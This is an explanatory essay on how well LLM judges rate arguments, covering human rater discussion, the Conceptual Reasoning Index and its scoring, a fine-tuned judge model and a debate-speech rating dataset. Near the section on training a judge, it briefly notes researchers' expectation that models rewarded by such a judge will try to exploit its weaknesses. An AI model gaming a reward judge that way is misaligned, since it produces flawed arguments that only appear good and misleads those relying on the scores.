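Besides pooling ratings or keeping them separate, researchers can ask raters to discuss their disagreements and rate again. Cooper and colleagues tested this on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. They gave their first ratings without seeing anyone else's, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings and some time discussing in writing. They were instructed to change a rating because of the arguments, not merely because others disagreed.

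The table shows how far each set of ratings was from the average of everyone's final ratings. The ranges run from the closest person to the most distant.

| Ratings | All 52 critiques | Critiques that everyone rated |
|---|---|---|
| People, before discussion | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| People, after discussion | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

GPT-5 was the best model in the paper, but it dates from 2025. On the smaller set, its ratings were about as far from the final average as the first ratings of the person who differed most from that average, although these figures are imprecise.

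The comparison favors people, because the average includes their own final ratings. For a critique with four raters, leaving a person out of the average would increase that person's distance from it by about a third. This would raise the largest final distance on all 52 critiques from 0.069 to no more than about 0.092, still well below GPT-5's. But people also had the advantage over GPT-5 of having heard one another's arguments.

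Comparing individual people with Cooper's first ratings avoids the problem of the average:

| Rater | Critiques | Rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's ratings were further from Cooper's than any of the three experts' were. But Cooper's first ratings are an imperfect standard too, since even the group's final average was 0.126 away from them on the 52 critiques.

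After the discussion, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to a gap of 0.3 or less between any two raters. Three remained large:

- On one item, the raters interpreted the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
- Another was about how compelling an intuitive example was, as with the critique about freedom.
- The third involved a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique says that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone who made such a proposal would already have taken that right into account.

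Rewriting the position could probably resolve the first and third disagreements. If the proposal said that equality outweighs the right to choose a home, for example, a critique that only mentioned the right would clearly be weak. But more context wouldn't settle whose intuition about freedom is correct.

### Correction or social pressure?

The raters' final agreement doesn't prove that they corrected errors, since people under social pressure also move closer together. The best evidence for correction comes from before the meetings, when Cooper rechecked most of her ratings with the judgments of the best LLMs available but without seeing the other raters'. Rechecking alone reduced her distance from the later group average from 0.123 to 0.077. Her distance after the discussion was between 0.058 and 0.069, so roughly 70% to 85% of the improvement came before anyone could pressure her. She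 thought looking again had helped much more than the LLMs.

This evidence is limited because it concerns one person, who also took part in the discussion. If the others moved their ratings toward hers there, her rechecked ratings would be closer to the final average even if they were no more accurate.

The causes of the disagreements also suggest that raters converged by correcting mistakes. Some had overlooked a possible reading of a text. Others had misjudged what proportion of a critique's claims were true, which was usually easy to fix. People with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct often ended up agreeing on how strong the critique was. If raters had converged because of pressure to conform, the three remaining disagreements would probably have narrowed as well.

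Pressure may have influenced ratings more in the middle of the scale. Cooper and colleagues say that when two people's ratings in that range differed by less than 0.3, they sometimes could find no concrete reason for the difference. If one of them changed their rating anyway, an argument could not have been the cause.

In a stronger test, new experts would rate the 52 critiques without seeing any earlier ratings. If their ratings were closer to the group's final average than to its initial average, the discussion probably corrected errors. The new experts should come from outside the group, because colleagues who share a philosophical outlook could also share a mistake that discussion among them would not reveal.

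Discussion also takes a lot of time. The meetings took eight or nine minutes per critique for the whole group, on top of the 5 to 15 minutes each person typically needs to rate a short item. A large site probably wouldn't do this for every comment, but it could for a small set of items used to test judges. The dataset keeps the original ratings, so researchers can still see how much people disagreed at first.

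### Independent reasoning, scored against a few experts

The basic prompt instructs the model to judge how good a critique is, thinking step by step, and doesn't mention the experts. The model is therefore supposed to rate independently, but its score depends on how close its ratings are to those of a few people. On the argument about Aunt Dahlia, this does little harm, because the experts can explain exactly why the first critique fails. On the critique about freedom, a model could lose points just for having a different intuition from Cooper's.

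Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest LLM judges. This can catch her mistakes, but only where the models disagree with her. If she and the models make the same mistake, it will stay in the dataset and raise the models' scores.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) described a larger version of the dataset, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the current score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. But given these totals, at least 782 critiques must have only one rating, so for most critiques the "average" is one person's rating.

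Using correlation also means that a model could score 100 while being far too strict, for example by giving every critique exactly half the experts' rating. Such a model would be useful for finding the best of several critiques, but not for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

The researchers estimate that an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain noise. A model that scored much higher might have learned the raters' quirks instead of becoming a better judge of arguments.

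The dataset makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest comes from a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory, each worth 20%, so the ceiling for the whole index is about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, as of August 10, 2026. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so its score on the argument dataset must be at least 56. Cooper and colleagues say the best scores on this dataset are still well below the ceiling, but they loosely expect models to start approaching it around August 2027.

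Other researchers have used the ratings as a standard. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scored models by how far their ratings were from those of a single reference rater on up to 747 critiques. Such a score measures how closely a model matches that person, including on items where other experts would disagree.

### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 experiment, fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to reproduce the ratings. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. Training rewarded the digit closest to the expert's rating and also other nearby digits.

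The model was scored on how well it ranked critiques of the same position. Only pairs in the wrong order were penalized, by the difference between the expert's two ratings. Reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of 0.02, while reversing critiques rated 0 and 1 adds a penalty of 1.

Training closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, but the researchers had stopped too early. When they trained the model for longer on one split of the data, its average error on new critiques fell to 0.053, compared with 0.111 before training and 0.076 after the shorter training.

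Most of the improvement came from rating bad critiques more accurately. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original model rated 29% of them at least 0.9, and the trained model rated none of them that high. Some of these critiques were in the dataset because earlier LLM judges had overrated them, so they may be harder for models to rate than typical bad critiques. The gains remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just learned to penalize certain phrases.

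These results suggest that the model mainly learned to recognize errors that most experts would notice. But the same training could teach it one expert's intuitions. If it learned from Cooper's rating of the critique about freedom, its own rating would move toward 3 out of 9, although the other three experts' ratings correspond to 6 or 7. Researchers could check for this by comparing the trained judge with the other experts on items where they disagree with Cooper.

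The trained judge also gives no reasons, so a user can't check whether it spotted a real flaw. The researchers hope to use such judges to reward other models for good arguments, and they expect those models to try to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A small bias in the judge could then matter much more than it does in a test.

### Debate speeches rated by many people

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on a dataset with many more raters and a much simpler question. The dataset contains 631 speeches on 76 topics, some by expert human debaters and others by older computer systems. For each speech, 15 crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

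The researchers replaced one person in each pair of raters with a model and measured agreement again. Some models agreed with the remaining person at least as well as another human did. One of them was Qwen-2.5-72B, which is now well out of date.

But the stronger models gave lower scores than people did, even when they ranked the speeches in much the same order. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human debaters' speeches an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, an average of about 1.5, almost two points lower than human raters gave them.

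Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging 15 people's scores may contribute to this difference by smoothing out extremes. That can explain why individual speeches rarely get an average of 1 or 5. But averaging the scores for each speech doesn't change the average for a group of speeches, so it can't explain why people gave a group a higher average than the model did.

The models may have been too harsh, or the crowd workers too generous. The ratings can't show which, because the question doesn't define a good speech. Someone listening casually might consider a fluent speech with weak arguments a good opening, while someone checking the logic might consider it a poor one. With the philosophical critiques, however, experts can use the rubric to explain why a rating is wrong, as they could with the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise.

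However, 15 raters show much better than one or two experts how an audience would react. A speechwriter who wants to persuade the public should care that people rated the GPT-2 speeches higher than the model did, even if the model was right about their logic. A researcher looking for the flaw in an argument would get more help from a judge that detected the weak logic.
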